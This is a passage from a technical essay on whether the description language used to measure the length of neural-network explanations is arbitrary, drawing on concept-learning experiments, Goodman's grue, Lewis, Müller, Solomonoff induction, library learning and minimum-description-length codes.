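Feldman focuses on six types of concept with three features and four members, which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman's formula lengths match this order exactly. However, he used approximate methods to find the formulas, and two of them are not the shortest possible. For example, his formula for type III has six literals, but "(not *a* and not *c*) or (not *b* and *c*)" has four and picks out the same objects.

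| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest with AND, OR and NOT | Shortest with XOR added |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the shorter formulas, type III ties with type II, and types III to V no longer have the same length. The match is therefore looser than Feldman reported, although type I is still the shortest and type VI the longest. Adding XOR, and counting it the same as the other operations, makes the match much worse. Type VI is the parity of three bits, so XOR makes its formula shorter than those of types III and IV, even though people find those types easier. These six cases therefore count against a language in which XOR adds no more length than AND.

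In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) systematically compared description languages. They taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people recruited online, calling each concept "wudsy", a word from an invented alien language. For each concept, participants saw 25 sets of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size. They judged which objects were wudsy and then saw the right answers. Some concepts needed only logical operations, such as "circle or blue", while others required comparing objects, such as "the unique largest".

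Piantadosi and colleagues then built a model of a learner for each candidate language. The model gives every primitive a probability, so rules with fewer and more probable primitives start out more likely. After each set, it makes the rules that fit the answers so far more probable, with some noise and fading memory. The researchers fitted the primitives' probabilities to people's answers on one sequence of examples per concept and tested the predictions on a second sequence.

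The table gives results for the concepts that need only logical operations. The gap is the difference in log-likelihood from the best model, so a smaller gap means better predictions. The last column gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each model explains.

| Model of the learner | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, "if … then", "if and only if" | 0 | 88% |
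| AND, OR, NOT, "if and only if" | 8 | 88% |
| AND of ORs | 36 | 89% |
| OR of ANDs | 47 | 89% |
| AND, OR, NOT | 130 | 87% |
| NAND ("not both") only | 519 | 84% |
| First language, no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, no rules | 7,338 | 55% |

NAND alone can express every logical rule, but it predicts human learning clearly worse than the richer sets. The five best-performing languages did not differ significantly, although repeated runs consistently ranked the first four above the rest. Removing the preference for short rules worsened predictions more than switching to any other complete set of primitives. People evidently favour short rules, but the experiment provides less evidence about the exact language in which those rules are short.

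"If and only if" is the opposite of XOR, but the success of the first two languages is compatible with the six types above because a language can include an operation and still give it a long code. Piantadosi and colleagues let each operation have its own probability, and "if and only if" turned out to have a low one, which corresponds to a longer code. People may have the operation available and still find it harder to use than AND. To match human difficulty, a description language therefore needs both suitable primitives and suitable lengths for them.

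For the full range of concepts, the best languages also included statements about some or all objects, but not about some or all properties of objects. In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs found signs that using a variable adds no complexity to the rules people consider. In codes for computers, however, variables usually add length. In binary lambda calculus, for instance, each use of a variable takes at least two bits.

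### A reference language for which readers?

Data like these could help to choose a reference language for short logical rules. The invariance theorem leaves that choice open because these rules are far shorter than most interpreters. For long tables, the choice between the leading candidates makes little difference, since defining XOR from AND, OR and NOT takes only 21 bits in the formula code used earlier.

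Explanations of networks also need concepts that these experiments didn't test. Piantadosi and colleagues took shape, colour and size for granted and compared only the operations that combine them. They also chose the concepts by hand and warned that their choices may not be representative of human concepts. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far Feldman's result extends beyond logical categories. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounts well for how people learn a wide range of two-dimensional categories. None of these studies measured how difficult people find a cosine, a rotation or a feature from a language model.

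Someone could apply the same method to such concepts by teaching people a network's features from examples and fitting a code to their mistakes. The result would measure how easily people discover a rule, which may differ from how easily they understand one explained to them. For example, a participant who never works out the rule "exactly one other object is blue" from examples can still understand the phrase immediately.

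A fitted code would also describe an average across people. In the wudsy experiment, some participants learned a difficult concept early and answered almost perfectly from then on, while others never learned it. Piantadosi and colleagues modelled only the average answers, and note that adults' primitives may include operations learned earlier in life. A code fitted to mathematicians would probably have a short description for "Fourier component", which a code fitted to the general public would have to spell out.

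## Whether every choice of language is arbitrary

A code fitted to mathematicians and a code fitted to the general public can give the same explanation very different lengths, and neither group is obviously the right one to ask. A sceptic can go further and argue that every choice of description language is arbitrary:

1. For any network, there is a universal language in which its whole table of answers takes one bit, because the language has the table built in.
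2. No formal property marks this language as worse than any other.
3. Several explanations of the same network can be equally faithful, so length has to choose between them.

The sceptic concludes that the verdict of the comparison reflects the language and not the network.

Müller's construction shows that the one-bit language exists, but such a language can't reverse every verdict. It can run any description from an ordinary language by adding one bit, so by the margin rule, an explanation that beats the table by more than one bit in the ordinary language also beats it in the one-bit language. The built-in table can only change a "no" to a "yes", by giving a short description to a network that has memorised its answers. The sceptic therefore has to show that nothing disqualifies such a language, and that the choice between explanations depends on length because faithfulness doesn't settle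 it.

### Many faithful explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of a small network that computes XOR. They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation to every neuron in it. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. Several can easily fit because a neuron's activation is a number, which has to be read as "true" or "false". For example, reading a neuron's high activation as "false" instead of "true" turns an AND into a "not both".

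They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. This gave 159 perfect matches with no unnecessary neurons. The two searches together produced 45,702 explanations, and preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow these to one.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a more general result about the search that starts from an algorithm. To test whether a network matches the algorithm, researchers replace some of the network's activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test needs a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect match always exists. Complex maps also passed more than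 80% of such tests on untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem. A complex map can do much of the computation itself, so an explanation that relies on one is short only if its measured length leaves out the map.

These results are good evidence that faithfulness alone doesn't determine a single explanation, but they don't show that the comparison with a lookup table is arbitrary. The table for XOR takes four bits, one for each entry. In the formula code used earlier, just defining XOR from AND, OR and NOT took 21 bits, so none of the logical explanations could be shorter than the table.

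For a larger network, the comparison requires only one faithful explanation shorter than the table, however many others exist. If the network for addition modulo 113 had 45,702 faithful explanations of 1,000 bits each, every one would be about 86,000 bits shorter than the table. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs still has to choose between explanations, and small differences in their lengths would depend on the language.

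Even then, researchers can choose between explanations by criteria other than length. The Clock and Pizza formulas select the same answers, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by the scores of a single isolated circle. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers test more strictly whether an algorithm matches the network, and state what practical purpose an explanation should serve. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique.

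### Grue and the theory with one axiom

Philosophers knew about the problem of arbitrary primitives long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that time.

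"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. Someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise. This definition has the same form and length as the definition of "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue".

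Arithmetic has operations like this too. Define a shifted addition by

*a* ⊕ *b* = *a* + *b* + [*a* ≥ 50] (mod 113),

where the bracket is 1 if *a* is at least 50 and 0 otherwise. At five bits per symbol and seven for the number 50, the bracket and its plus sign add 27 bits to the rule for ordinary addition. In a language that has ⊕ as a primitive, ordinary addition is *a* ⊕ *b* − [*a* ≥ 50] (mod 113), which is 27 bits longer than *a* ⊕ *b*. Which operation is simpler depends entirely on the primitives. But the lookup table has about 87,000 bits, so a difference of 27 bits has no effect on whether either rule is shorter than the table.

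Goodman's main worry was about prediction, and it disappears when an explanation covers a finite list of inputs and we can run the network on all of them. For numbers modulo 113, we can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and see whether it computes + or ⊕, so no pair is left unexamined like some of the emeralds in Goodman's example. The worry still applies to a language model, which accepts far more texts than anyone could run, so an explanation that fits every text tried so far may still fail on others.

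David Lewis gave a more extreme example in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that the laws of nature belong to the true theory with the best balance of simplicity and strength, where strength is how much a theory rules out. For any theory T, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that holds of exactly the things in worlds where T is true. With F as a primitive, the single axiom "everything is F" is true in exactly the same worlds as T. Every theory therefore has an equivalent with one very short axiom, so simplicity can no longer distinguish between theories.

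The same trick works for a network. Let F be true of exactly those networks that give the same answers as this one on all inputs. "This network is F" describes the whole table with one primitive. Anyone who knows "green" and "blue" can define "grue" in a sentence, but a definition of F for a network with 12,769 unrelated answers has to include all of them.

Lewis's solution was to allow only predicates for natural properties, which make the things that share them genuinely similar. Mass and charge are typical examples, and Lewis expected physics to discover the complete list. He also allowed properties to be natural to a lesser degree if one can define them fairly simply from the perfectly natural ones.

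This would rule out F, but it gives little help in choosing a language for a network, because nobody has a list of the natural properties of number tables or activations. Starting from mass and charge would mean describing the computer chip, which would take far longer than listing the weights. The idea that naturalness comes in degrees is more useful, because modular addition has a short definition in any familiar set of primitives and a table of unrelated answers does not. But judging whether a definition is "too complicated" again requires measuring its length in some language.

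Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender gave a relativist answer in *A Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (2009). They object that scientists could have an excellent theory and never find out whether its terms pick out Lewis's natural properties. They also argue that we can compare the simplicity of theories only within one vocabulary. They conclude that laws are relative to a choice of basic kinds, so physics, biology and economics can each have their own kinds and laws. "Everything is F" may well be the best theory for someone who takes F as basic, but this doesn't affect the laws in any other vocabulary.

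Under relativism, anyone who gives a verdict on a network must state the description language used. This is right for single-digit addition, whose table is too short for the margin rule to guarantee much. But it is too cautious for addition modulo 113, where the margin is large enough that the verdict would be the same in many other languages.

### Letting machines emulate one another

If a formal property could separate ordinary machines from those with a built-in answer, we wouldn't need Lewis's natural properties. Müller looked for such a property in how easily universal machines emulate one another. His machine U_bad has a million coin tosses built in. It takes one bit to make U_bad emulate the ordinary machine U_nice, but about a million bits to make U_nice emulate U_bad.

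Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine processes the rest of its input as a new machine would, so the bits trace a walk from machine to machine. The walk visits only universal machines. If both possible bits lead to a universal machine, the walk takes each with probability one half, and if only one does, it takes that bit. Müller hoped that the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run. These shares, called a stationary distribution, would measure how natural each machine is without relying on any one of them.

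He proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof uses a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. When a block contains only zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, so M₁ is universal too. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. Mᵢ is the machine when it is about to read the block of *i* bits. A random block of *i* bits is all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁱ, and otherwise Mᵢ becomes Mᵢ₊₁.

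The probability that a walk starting at M₁ never meets a block of zeros is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

From M₅ it is about 94%, and from M₁₀ about 99.8%. The walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, and after each visit it has at least a 29% chance of never returning. It therefore returns to any given machine only finitely many times, so its long-run share of time at each machine is zero, and the shares can't add up to one. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

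Müller shows that excluding machines like M₁ leaves another problem, which comes from renaming the outputs. Suppose a program swaps two strings, such as the million coin tosses *s* and the string 0, whenever either is the output of any machine. If one machine emulated another after reading certain bits, its renamed version emulates the renamed version of the other after reading the same bits. The walk therefore keeps the same structure, although the renamed U_nice prints *s* as easily as U_nice printed 0.

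Müller derives two results from this symmetry. First, suppose a set of machines contains every renamed version of its members, and there are enough renamings to turn any string into infinitely many others. A stationary distribution would then have to give infinitely many strings the same probability, which is impossible unless they all get zero. Second, if a smaller set does have a stationary distribution, the renamed set has a matching one, so we can't use the walk to tell which of the two sets is the natural one.

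Some smaller sets do have stationary distributions, including suitable finite ones, though Müller knew of no interesting example. Even in those sets, his general bound on the shares doesn't guarantee the ranking he wanted. Under that bound, U_bad could have up to twice the share of U_nice, because U_bad needs only one bit to emulate U_nice.

These results concern this particular random walk. Müller also argues that every other attempt to remove the constant must fail because of renaming, but he presents this as his opinion and gives no proof. He gives the example of a box of gas. You can write its state as a string in many ways, such as positions before velocities or the reverse. Each way gives a different complexity, and he sees no reason to prefer one.

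The argument is less convincing for a network's table. Reversing the order of the entries is a harmless renaming, and its program is short. The program for a renaming that swaps a table of 12,769 unrelated answers with a table of zeros has to contain those answers, so it is about 87,000 bits long. One could exclude the swap by allowing only renamings with short programs. But measuring a program's length requires a language, so this rule works only for someone who has already chosen one.

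### Restricting the class of machines

Bauwens and colleagues report that Kolmogorov doubted anyone could choose a reference language in a non-arbitrary way. It may only be possible to exclude unreasonable candidates. They examine one of the obvious formal requirements, universality. A language is optimal if its shortest programs are never more than a constant longer than those of any other language. Universality sounds stricter, because it also requires an interpreter for every other language. But Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal language, there is a universal one that gives every string exactly the same complexity. Some string of zeros begins no shortest program in the optimal language, so one can put the interpreters after that string without changing any complexity. Requiring universality therefore excludes none of the complexity measures that optimal languages give.

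Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) states the short compiler assumption, that for any two natural formal systems of equal power, a single short program in one can interpret all programs of the other. U_nice and U_bad can't both be natural under this assumption, since the interpreter in one direction takes about a million bits. But the assumption doesn't show which to reject, because U_bad and other machines with the same string built in can run one another with short interpreters. As a group, they meet the condition just as well as the ordinary languages do.

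The assumption does provide a claim that one can check for languages people use. None of the interpreters between small languages listed earlier took more than 5,495 bits, far less than a margin of 86,000. For somewhat larger languages, the constant may be much bigger. Bauwens and colleagues recall that a Pascal interpreter or compiler could fit into several kilobytes on early home computers, and they suggest constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. The upper end of this range would exceed the margin.

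Leonid Levin, who also worked on the theory in the 1970s, wanted much smaller constants because complexity often appears in an exponent. When a length is converted into a probability, a difference of 30 bits changes the result by a factor of about a billion. He proposed a specific optimal language and thought that some version of it would differ from other natural choices by no more than several tens of bits. Constants this small would also settle the comparison for single-digit addition, since a rule of 100 bits leaves a margin of 325 bits. But Levin didn't prove his estimate, and he thought that limiting the differences to a few bits would require a very explicit definition of "natural". According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used his language since.

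Soklakov (2002) points out in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* that an unknown constant makes it impossible to choose between simple hypotheses. Astronomers found Kepler's ellipses simpler than the Copernican system with its many epicycles, but on some machines the Copernican system has the shorter description. He suggests that people agree about such cases because their brains are similar enough to act as nearly the same reference computer.

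His mathematical example of a restricted class starts from the idea that, at a given level of technology, a more powerful computer needs a more complicated design. He fixes a universal machine U and builds a family of machines around it. For equivalent programs, the complexity of the machine plus the length of the program is the same throughout the family. If a built-in table makes a machine's programs 87,000 bits shorter, the machine must be 87,000 bits more complex.

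Within this family, a built-in table saves nothing overall. But every machine's complexity is measured on U, so someone has to choose U first, and a U with the table already built in would count as simple. The total is also the same only up to a constant that Soklakov doesn't calculate. The family is most useful for showing that a trade-off between machines and programs is possible once everyone agrees on a plain starting point.

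A different approach is to judge a machine's simplicity by what one can prove about it. Calude (2009), in *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines*, proposes three criteria. The first is whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to prove that the machine is universal. The second is whether these axioms are enough to prove that its halting probability, the chance that it stops when it reads random bits, is random. The third is how many binary digits of this probability the standard axioms of set theory can determine. For each criterion, some universal machines meet it and others do not.

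Calude doesn't discuss machines with built-in answers, but these criteria wouldn't exclude them. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that U_nice is universal. Since U_bad does whatever U_nice does after reading a 1, one more step proves that U_bad is universal too. By a theorem that Calude cites, the axioms then also prove that its halting probability is random. As for the digits, U_bad stops after reading 0, which happens half the time, and otherwise behaves like U_nice. Its halting probability is therefore

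Ω_bad = 1/2 + Ω_nice/2.

In binary, this puts a 1 in front of the digits of Ω_nice and changes nothing else, so set theory can determine exactly one more digit for U_bad than for U_nice. If one builds the answer into a machine of Robert Solovay's for which set theory can't determine any digit, the result has only one digit that set theory can determine. The criteria measure how much one can prove about a machine, which has little to do with whether it contains a particular table.

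The most familiar measure of a universal Turing machine's size, its number of states and symbols, works better. Calude mentions the search for the smallest machine by this measure and lists one by Yurii Rogozhin with four states and six symbols. It has 24 instructions. Each specifies one of six symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and one of four next states or a halt, which makes 60 options. Describing the whole machine therefore takes 24 × log₂(60), or about 142 bits, far too few to contain a table of 87,000 bits.

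So a formal property can exclude the one-bit language, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but any property that does so depends on an earlier choice. Counting states and symbols treats a Turing machine's instruction table as the standard way to describe a machine, and someone could design another kind of machine for which the built-in table counts as a single part. The smallest machines may also make poor reference languages, because the invariance theorem might not cover a machine that requires its programs in a wasteful code.

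### Predictions that converge

Another reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data. This argument comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which one feeds random bits to a universal machine and treats the probability of each output as a forecast. A program of *L* bits contributes 2⁻ᴸ to the probability of whatever it prints, so sequences with short programs start out more likely. Two universal machines may give very different forecasts at first, but with probability one, their forecasts become more and more alike as the sequence gets longer.

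For a finite table, the speed matters more than the limit. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) measures forecasts by their log loss, which is −log₂(*p*) bits when the forecaster gave the actual outcome probability *p*. It shows that a weighted mixture of forecasters has a total loss at most −log₂(*w*) bits higher than any forecaster in it, where *w* is that forecaster's initial weight. A machine U that runs V with an interpreter of *c* bits gives V's forecasts a weight of at least 2⁻ᶜ, so U's total loss is at most *c* bits higher than V's, however long the sequence is.

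Suppose a 1,000-bit program in V prints the table for addition modulo 113, and an interpreter for V takes 829 bits in U. The total loss on U is then at most 1,829 bits over all 12,769 entries, compared with 87,000 bits for random guessing. Each entry whose correct answer has a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so at most 1,829 entries, or 14% of the table, can be of this kind. For single-digit addition, a 100-bit rule and the same interpreter give a limit of 929 bits, which is uninformative because random guessing loses only 425 bits on that table.

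The reply also covers some cases where answers are built into the machine. Suppose a machine stores a table of random answers and initially gives it a probability of one half. If the network under study adds correctly, its answers will soon differ from the stored ones, and the machine will drop the table after adding about one bit to the total description length. But if the table holds the answers that the network under study has memorised, the two will always match. The machine then needs one bit to describe all 12,769 memorised answers, and more data from the same network doesn't help.

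The order of the choices therefore matters. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the complexity per bit becomes the same on both, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Choosing the language before training the network avoids the second situation, but the sequence still ends after 12,769 entries. Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions, since for any two of Solomonoff's predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

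Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory supports a preference for short programs at all. The predictors work because they give some weight to every possibility in a very large class. One can define the same predictors using other random sources instead of fair coin tosses, and then a high probability no longer corresponds directly to a short program. If he is right, the success of universal prediction is not a reason to prefer the shorter of two equally faithful explanations.

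A more serious difficulty for the convergence reply is that its guarantee of long-run agreement applies to Solomonoff's forecasts, which no program can calculate. In practice one has to use computable approximations, and these don't always converge with one another. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why. For any computable forecaster, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A program can carry out this construction, so the sequence is computable, but the forecaster loses at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. Another computable forecaster that includes this program in its mixture will learn the sequence with a fixed total loss, so the two will disagree forever.

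This dilemma matters less for a finite table. We can calculate the mixture exactly if we use a finite list of programs and limit how long each may run. The additional loss is still at most −log₂(*w*) bits, because this bound doesn't depend on convergence. But somebody must choose the list and the weights, and they could include a program that prints the network's own table and give it a weight of one half.

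## Charging for the language and testing a verdict in several languages

Moving a network's own table from the description into the list of programs doesn't make the table simpler. Several procedures limit such moves, and the most direct one counts the bits in both the description and the list.

### Paying for definitions

Let D_B(P) be the *definition cost* of the primitives P, meaning the bits needed to define them in a plainer base language B, and L_P(E) the length of an explanation E that uses them. The charged length is

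L_B(E) = D_B(P) + L_P(E).

The definitions followed by the explanation form a single description in B, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest description in B. Adding a primitive that contains a table of unrelated answers doesn't reduce this total, because the primitive's definition is as long as the table.

An explanation's length should include definitions of only the primitives it uses, not a whole language such as LambdaLisp. The researcher should also use the shortest definition available for each primitive. If a network adds correctly modulo 113, the researcher can define its built-in table by the addition rule in about 1,200 bits instead of listing the answers. If the answers are unrelated, the researcher has to list them because no short rule generates them.

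The definitions themselves use the primitives of the base, which are still free. Charging for those requires an even plainer language, whose primitives are free in turn, and this regress has no natural end. But stopping at different points matters less than it might seem. Suppose one researcher stops at B and another at B′. The interpreter argument then gives

L_B′(E) ≤ L_B(E) + K_B′(B).

Once the definitions of the special primitives P count toward the description length, two researchers' measurements can no longer differ by however many bits either of them hid in a primitive. They can differ by at most the length of the interpreter between their base languages, and the margin rule applies to that length. For the small languages measured earlier, this interpreter is short compared with the table for addition modulo 113 but often longer than the addition table for single digits.

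Charging for the language fails if someone picks a base language that already contains the network's answers. The procedure relies on people agreeing that the base language is plain, and the attempts to define a natural machine did not produce a neutral test of plainness.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Several explanations can share one definition. Library learning, a method in which a program builds its own collection of reusable operations, makes use of this. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

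L(library) + Σ L(programᵢ | library).

The first term is the definition cost, counted once. The sum covers the programs for all tasks, each written with the library's operations.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) alternates between searching for programs that solve its tasks and looking for code that those programs share. It adds a shared piece of code to its library if this reduces the total length. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number look different in basic instructions, but both apply an operation to each element. The system searched about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting these two programs to find this shared pattern.

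On 109 tasks with lists of numbers, the system built a library of around 20 operations. Its program for sorting a list calls five functions, compared with 32 when the same program is written in the starting primitives. One library operation finds the *n*th largest number. It uses another that finds the maximum, which in turn uses one that filters a list. If only the sorting program used these operations, moving them into a library would save nothing, because their definitions would contain the calls removed from the program.

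Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that store whole solutions as new primitives. Each solved task then takes one symbol, as with the built-in table. The full DreamCoder solved more of the withheld tasks than these versions in every domain.

The system also reached similar libraries from different starting points. In the list tasks, it began with operations such as *map*, which applies a function to each element of a list. In another experiment, it began with only recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of LISP, and rebuilt *map* and other standard operations while learning to solve 20 basic programming tasks. This took about five days on 64 processors. The result suggests that the choice of base language can affect the search more than it affects the resulting library. But the researchers had chosen typical introductory exercises, for which these operations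 were already known to be useful.

For networks too, if a definition takes D bits and each use saves *s* bits, the savings equal the definition's length after D/*s* uses. Suppose again that the Fourier transform takes 500 bits to define. Spread over 100 networks that use it, the definition adds five bits to each explanation. Storing one network's unrelated answers as an 87,000-bit primitive adds 870 bits to each explanation, but only that network's explanation can use the primitive.

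Sharing can mislead when many networks memorise the same answers. If 100 networks store the same random table, a primitive for that table reduces each explanation to about 870 bits, although none has learned a rule. A fair baseline also counts the lookup table only once for all 100 networks, which removes the apparent saving. If the 100 networks add modulo 113 instead, they also share one table, but the addition rule is still far shorter than that table.

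How much a library can save depends on what the tasks have in common. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* describes this by the entropy rate of a problem domain, H, which lies between 0 and 1. Libraries can supply at most a share 1 − H of a program's code, so the limit is 60% when H is 0.4. For unrelated tables H is 1, so no library helps.

Reuse can fall well short of what designers intend. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that use language models to build mathematical libraries. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the model during its final proof attempts. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. TroVE, which writes Python functions, reused a learned function in only three correct solutions across 3,201 test questions. A version of LEGO-Prover that could not share lemmas between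 problems solved only one fewer problem, though the test covered just 12.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a later study of LEGO-Prover, found that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE failed because its test questions are too varied to share much beyond what standard Python libraries already provide. These failures show that one should count how often a library's entries are used instead of assuming that they are, but they don't show that a shared library for networks is impossible.

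Even human-written libraries contain much that is used only once. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured libraries in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In Mathlib, the large community library of mathematics, 31% of the text belongs to definitions and theorems used exactly once inside the library. The figures are 36% and 43% for two other human-written libraries and 37% to 61% for four AI-generated ones. Splitting off a step that is used once may help a reader, but it doesn't shorten the total, because the text must still include the step, along with its name and a reference to it.

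### Choosing the language in advance

If a researcher chooses the language before the answers exist, the counting argument for short descriptions applies in full.

A researcher can try several languages and use whichever gives the shortest description, provided that they publish the complete list before the test. With *m* languages on the list, the chance of an accidental saving rises at most *m*-fold, so subtracting log₂(*m*) bits from the margin restores the original guarantee. This correction is only about 10 bits for 1,000 languages and 20 bits for a million.

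For a network that memorises random answers, the researcher has to choose the description language before anyone draws those answers. Choosing it just before training is too late if the researcher has already seen the training data, because they could have built the answers into the language.

Choosing a description language in advance doesn't make it a good one. Someone who commits to writing descriptions as an OR of ANDs will find no short description of parity.

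The language may include knowledge from earlier networks. After Nanda and colleagues' work, a researcher may include cosines in the language for the next network that does addition, because the definition of a cosine doesn't depend on that network's weights. To test whether a library suits networks it did not come from, a researcher could build it from half of a collection of networks and measure explanation lengths on the other half. Ellis and colleagues split tasks this way, using half of their 218 list problems for learning and half for testing.

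### Codes with a worst-case guarantee

Normalised maximum likelihood is a way of coding data that treats every member of a chosen class of models alike. Each model gives every possible table a probability. For a table *y*, let p*(*y*) be the highest probability that any model in the class gives it. The code then gives the observed table *x* the probability

p(*x*) = p*(*x*) / Σ p*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible tables. The description of *x* is longer than under the best model for *x* by

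log₂ Σ p*(*y*) bits.

This excess is the same for every table, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. A code that shortens one table's description must give that table a higher probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other table then gets a lower probability and a longer description.

The class of rules *ua* + *vb* + *w* (mod 113), where *u*, *v* and *w* are fixed numbers from 0 to 112, contains 113³ = 1,442,897 rules, and each gives its own table probability 1. Every table in the class therefore takes log₂(1,442,897), or about 20.5 bits. Ordinary addition takes as many bits as 57*a* + 12*b* + 90, which removes one source of arbitrariness.

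The class can also allow errors. Suppose each answer deviates from the rule with some unknown probability, and all wrong answers are equally likely. For a single rule, not knowing the error rate adds about seven bits over 12,769 answers, whether the network makes 100 errors or 5,000. With all the rules included, the excess is at most 28 bits.

But somebody still has to choose the class. If it contains every possible table, each takes 87,000 bits and the code is just the lookup table. If it contains only addition and one memorised table, each takes a single bit. Describing the class also requires a language, so the problem of counting the length of definitions returns. Nobody can calculate the sum in practice for a class as large as all the functions a transformer can learn.

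Gauderis and colleagues mention a variant with a "luckiness function", which gives shorter codes to models one hopes are right, such as those people can understand. If that hope fails, the code is longer than it had to be, but a worst-case guarantee remains. In the example, one could reserve half the probability for the eight rules whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Each of these then takes four bits instead of 20.5, and every other rule takes only one more bit.

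### A pretrained model as a free primitive

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. In the conditional version, the program may also read the weights of a pretrained language model, which act as an enormous primitive in the description language and don't count toward the program's length. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task.

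They estimated only the conditional version. The other version would require finding a short program that solves the task without any pretrained model, which they consider difficult. For the conditional version, they tried prompts, small sets of training examples and changes to the weights, and recorded the shortest program for each score.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

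Further training after pretraining made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, 67.6%. After further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better. With random weights, the best score was 1.1%. The further training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the change.

The definition is far longer than the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that a task's complexity without the model is at most its complexity with the model, plus the model's description length and a constant. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take 512 billion bits, more than 100 million times the length of the 4,358-bit program. Ordinary file compression saved only about a fifth. Even spread over a million tasks, the weights would add about half a million bits to each. The 4,358-bit figure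 therefore measures how much one has to add to a model that already exists, not how short a complete explanation of the model's arithmetic would be.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as the base language and do not count the length of its libraries. They acknowledge that this rule "could be abused", because one could put the whole program into a library, and say that they did not do so. The convention still affects the smallest figures. Except for the method that stores a full copy of the weights, every script takes at least 2,832 bits, so at least 65% of the 4,358-bit total is Python code. Another programming language could easily change that total by half. The drop from five million bits to about 10,000 depends much less on the choice of language, since it is many times the length of even the LambdaLisp interpreter. Both figures are only upper limits on the length of the shortest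 programs.

### Limiting the observer's computation

The shortest program for some data may take longer to run than anyone could wait. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)).

This is a two-part code with a limit on the program's running time, where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The length |P| is called the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computation can find. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

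Their experiments with cellular automata illustrate the two terms. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates under three different rules. Rule 15 produced little randomness and left little to learn. The results of rule 30 were almost completely random to the networks. Rule 54 produced a mixture of randomness and patterns and had the highest epiplexity.

The time limit doesn't remove the choice of language, since the definition starts from one fixed universal machine. It also makes changing machines harder, because an interpreter takes time as well as bits, so a program that meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another. The limit doesn't exclude a machine with a built-in table either, since such a machine can print the table quickly.

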